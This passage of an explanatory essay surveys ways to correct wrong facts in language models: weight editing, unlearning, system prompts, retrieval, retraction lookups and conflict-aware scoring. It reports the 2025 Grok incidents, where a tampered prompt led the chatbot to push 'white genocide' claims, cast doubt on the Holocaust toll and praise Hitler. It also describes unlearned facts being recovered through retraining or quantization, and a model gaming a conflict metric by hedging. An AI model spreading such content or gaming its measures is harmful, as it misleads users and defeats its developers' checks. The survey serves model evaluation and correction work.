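Knowledge editing changes a few weights directly instead of training on text. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced one of the best-known methods in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They treat part of a middle layer, a table of weights W, as a store of facts. When the model processes the name of a country, this part receives a list of numbers k (the key) and produces another list, Wk (the value), which later layers use to compute the answer.

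To make the model give a different answer, they find a value v that leads to it and replace W with

W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Multiplying the new table by k gives exactly v. The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text, and including it keeps the change small for other subjects.

Model editing requires a single new answer, so it suits a corrected birth date better than a disputed score. It also works less well in ordinary use than early tests suggested. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues tested edited models by having them write out their own answers. The edits succeeded 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 96.8 percent in earlier reports. Most of the gap came from a flaw in the older tests, which fed the model the correct answer one token at a time as it responded. Yang and colleagues also found that the methods failed badly after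 1,000 edits in a row.

Edits also do poorly on indirect questions. Slocum and colleagues compared editing with training on synthetic documents and found that edited facts did not hold up well in related tasks or when challenged. An edit to one country's score could therefore correct the model's direct answer, but the model might still answer six when asked about 1,000 adults.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove information from a model without replacing it. A typical method trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely while keeping its performance on other text. This would suit bixonimania, which has no correct prevalence to replace the figure of 1 in 90,000.

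Much of the information these methods seem to remove can be recovered. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained them on some of those facts and tested them on the others. The retraining could not teach the models the other facts, yet they recovered 88 percent of their accuracy from before unlearning, so most of the information must have remained in the weights.

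Even routine compression can reverse unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested models after rounding their weights to four bits, a common way to make them cheaper to run. Models that retained an average of 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge before rounding retained 83 percent afterward. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that they often rounded to the same values as the original weights.

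If a model can be made to reveal a dangerous fact after unlearning, the failure is serious, because somebody may deliberately try to recover that fact. A person who asks about a country's score isn't trying to restore an old error, so unlearning could still help if later fine-tuning or compression didn't restore the error by accident. To check for this, a developer would have to repeat the tests on the exact version that users receive.

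### Grok's instructions in 2025

The quickest correction is to change the system prompt, which is text that a developer places before every conversation. A new prompt takes effect immediately and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Strictly, this isn't post-training, but it has the same purpose. Two incidents at Elon Musk's company xAI show that a prompt change can also make answers worse.

On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. It then started publishing its system prompts.

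That week, Grok also gave the established figure of about six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, then cast doubt on it, saying that numbers can be manipulated for political purposes. A later reply from Grok attributed this to the unauthorised change, but a chatbot's explanation of its own output is weak evidence, so the cause is uncertain. The model had plainly learned the correct number, but its answer still gave readers a reason to distrust it.

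In early July, xAI added an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction. xAI later apologized and blamed outdated code, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok more likely to echo extremist posts on X. The published instruction may therefore have been only part of the cause.

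A prompt that tells a model to warn users about national IQ figures would work the same way as one that tells it to stop warning them. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but the promise doesn't cover other companies that build on its models. The Model Spec makes truthfulness a default that an explicit instruction can override.

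### Which documents a model follows

Supplying better documents avoids the problem of changing weights. The results from Zhang and colleagues show how much this can help and how much a bad document can hurt:

| Documents supplied | GPT-4o, correct answers | GPT-4.1 mini, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 80.2% |
| Correct one | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Incorrect one | 64.5% | 42.3% |
| Correct, then incorrect | 94.5% | 83.3% |
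| Incorrect, then correct | 81.1% | 78.8% |

Both models did worse with only the incorrect document than with no document, partly because the prompt told them to answer from the supplied text. That instruction doesn't explain why GPT-4o lost 13 points when the order of the two documents was reversed. A search tool that ranks a popular site above a careful study could have a similar effect.

A model might do better if it considered who published each document. Schuster and colleagues found that 13 models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals, until the weaker source's information appeared twice. To test why repetition had this effect, they gave the models tables about invented people, places and organisations. A government source supported one version of a detail, and social media users supported the other.

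The models responded mostly to repeated text and very little to the number of people behind it. Compared with a single copy of a table, the average preference shifted by 33.9 percentage points when two users each had their own copy, and by 30.0 points when one user's table appeared twice, although the second copy added no evidence. When a single table listed both users as its sources, the shift was only 6.2 points.

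This suggests a simple precaution for disputed statistics. If a search returns ten pages with the same country table, the software could show the model the table once, with the ten pages' addresses above it. Schuster and colleagues point out that real duplicates are harder to recognise than those in their study, and a table sorted differently would need more flexible matching.

Instructing the models to ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning worked better. The method trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to keep its original answer when a table was repeated, and added a prompt about credibility. In one comparison, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, a drop of 79.2 percent, while the model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government source. The method also worked on source types absent from the training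 examples, though only in multiple-choice questions about invented facts.

A preference for institutional sources isn't always desirable. A model with this preference would favor a government's own statistics office over an independent economist, and a journal that published a disputed table over a blogger who found the error.

### Sources that models were told to ignore

An obviously fictional source should be easier for a model to ignore. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) invented institutions, crimes and disasters, and had GPT-4o describe them in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, forums and fan fiction. In one example, an encyclopedia article puts a disability institute's budget at $11 billion, and a short story puts it at $9.5 billion.

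In the hardest test, the only relevant document was unreliable. The models were told to ignore untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" if they had nothing better. Every model failed more than 35 percent of the time, and most repeated the unreliable figure almost every time. The models did much better when a reliable document was also present, especially those that reason before they answer.

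All the models could identify the better sources when asked. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that the models recognise differences in quality but struggle not to copy a number they are given. The hardest test is the most realistic one for obscure statistics, where a ranking site may be the only page with a figure. It closely resembles the Google searches of 2024 that returned 45.07 for Sierra Leone.

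The models in that study date from mid-2025 or earlier, but research from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews 116 works and warns that being faithful to a document is different from being correct. Some methods make a model rely more on the supplied text by favouring words that become less likely when the text is removed. If the text contains a wrong figure, these methods may favour that figure. Huang also reports an experiment in which keeping labels showing each passage's source raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on another.

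### Retraction lookups

Software can check some sources for retractions before passing them to the model. It searches a retraction database for a paper's DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to articles, and can drop or label the paper if it finds a match. The Retraction Watch database has been free to use since 2023, when Crossref, the organisation that registers most journal DOIs, acquired it.

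Looking up a paper's retraction status in a database is much more reliable than relying on a model's recall, because Thelwall's offline models recalled so few retractions. A lookup also reflects a retraction as soon as the database lists it. The search tool Consensus cited far fewer retracted papers after it added retraction data.

Labelling a retracted paper is usually better than dropping it, because a paper retracted for plagiarism may still be right and a user may want to know what happened to a famous study. The label should include the reason for the retraction. Retraction lookups can't help with a blog that repeats a retracted figure without a DOI, or with a book such as *IQ and the Wealth of Nations*, which no journal can retract.

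### Answers that report the dispute

For a contested figure, a good answer gives the main estimates and explains why they differ. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, developed a method to measure whether models do this. The method splits an answer into single claims and checks each one against every retrieved document. One score is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. The other is the number of documents that contradict a claim divided by the number that either support or contradict it, averaged over all claims.

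Suppose a model retrieves five pages about the country, three that give an average of 62 and two that give 78. Three pages support the claim "The average is 62" and two contradict it, so its second score is 2/5, or 0.4. The claim "Some sources give 62 and others give 78" scores 0, because Liu and colleagues count a document as support even if it backs only part of a claim, so none of the five pages counts against it.

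In one study, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B answered 100 contentious questions with conflicting documents. For all three models, just over half the claims in their answers conflicted with at least one document. Asking for a balanced answer barely helped. It lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's share of conflicting claims from 51.3 to 50.4 percent, and a stronger request lowered it to 50.2 percent but raised Qwen3-32B's share from 53.9 to 55.8 percent. But feeding the detected conflicts back to a model made its answers more truthful on a separate set of questions. Telling a model which claims conflict with its sources may be more useful than a general request for balance.

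A model trained on this measure could score perfectly by writing "estimates vary" about everything. Such answers would be useless and would break Anthropic's rule against deliberate vagueness.

A bare range such as "between 62 and 81" can also mislead, because it gives the weakest sample as much influence as the strongest, and one absurd new page could stretch it down to 45. For sub-Saharan Africa, a better answer would explain that Lynn and Meisenberg got 69 after excluding samples that averaged above 75, that Wicherts and colleagues got about 80 using published selection rules, and that both numbers are test scores of uncertain meaning. This answer is longer, but it shows the reader why the second estimate deserves more weight.

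### Arguments for and against later corrections

After pretraining, a developer can correct a model by changing a prompt or a lookup within a day of a retraction, and can undo the change if the retraction turns out to be mistaken. Fine-tuning takes longer but costs far less than pretraining. With either method, the model keeps what it learned about the dispute, so it can explain to a user why a figure is doubtful.

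Critics can reply that such corrections often change only a model's direct answers. Using indirect probes, Shrivastava and Holtzman found associations behind national IQ answers in models trained to refuse the question. Waight and colleagues found that the effects of state media persisted in newer commercial models despite their post-training. Correcting only direct answers was easier to defend when chatbots mostly answered questions, because those answers were what most people saw. But an AI agent that allocates a school budget or builds a forecast may use a country's score without displaying it, so indirect tests become more important as people delegate more work.

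Later corrections also give considerable power to whoever writes the guidance. Nossel, in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, calls Anthropic's document heartening and earnest but also "deeply alarming", and argues for outside oversight. The legal scholar Yuval Shany welcomes it as a contribution to transparency, according to a University of Oxford summary, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Both views can be right. Filtering gives a company the same power less visibly, since outsiders can read a constitution but seldom see a list of deleted pages. But publication alone doesn't prevent bad instructions. xAI promised in May 2025 to publish its prompts, and the events of July still happened.

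False balance is a risk mainly when a developer applies one template to every doubtful claim. A researcher invented the disease bixonimania, and an answer that said so would be better than one that presented "supporters and critics" of it. An answer about a retracted trial should give the reason for the retraction and the results of any later trials. Only an answer about a contested source should give several estimates, and even then it should explain which samples are better. Preference training can teach these differences if the raters know them, but raters who can't tell a contested table from a discredited one will probably reward whichever reply sounds more balanced.
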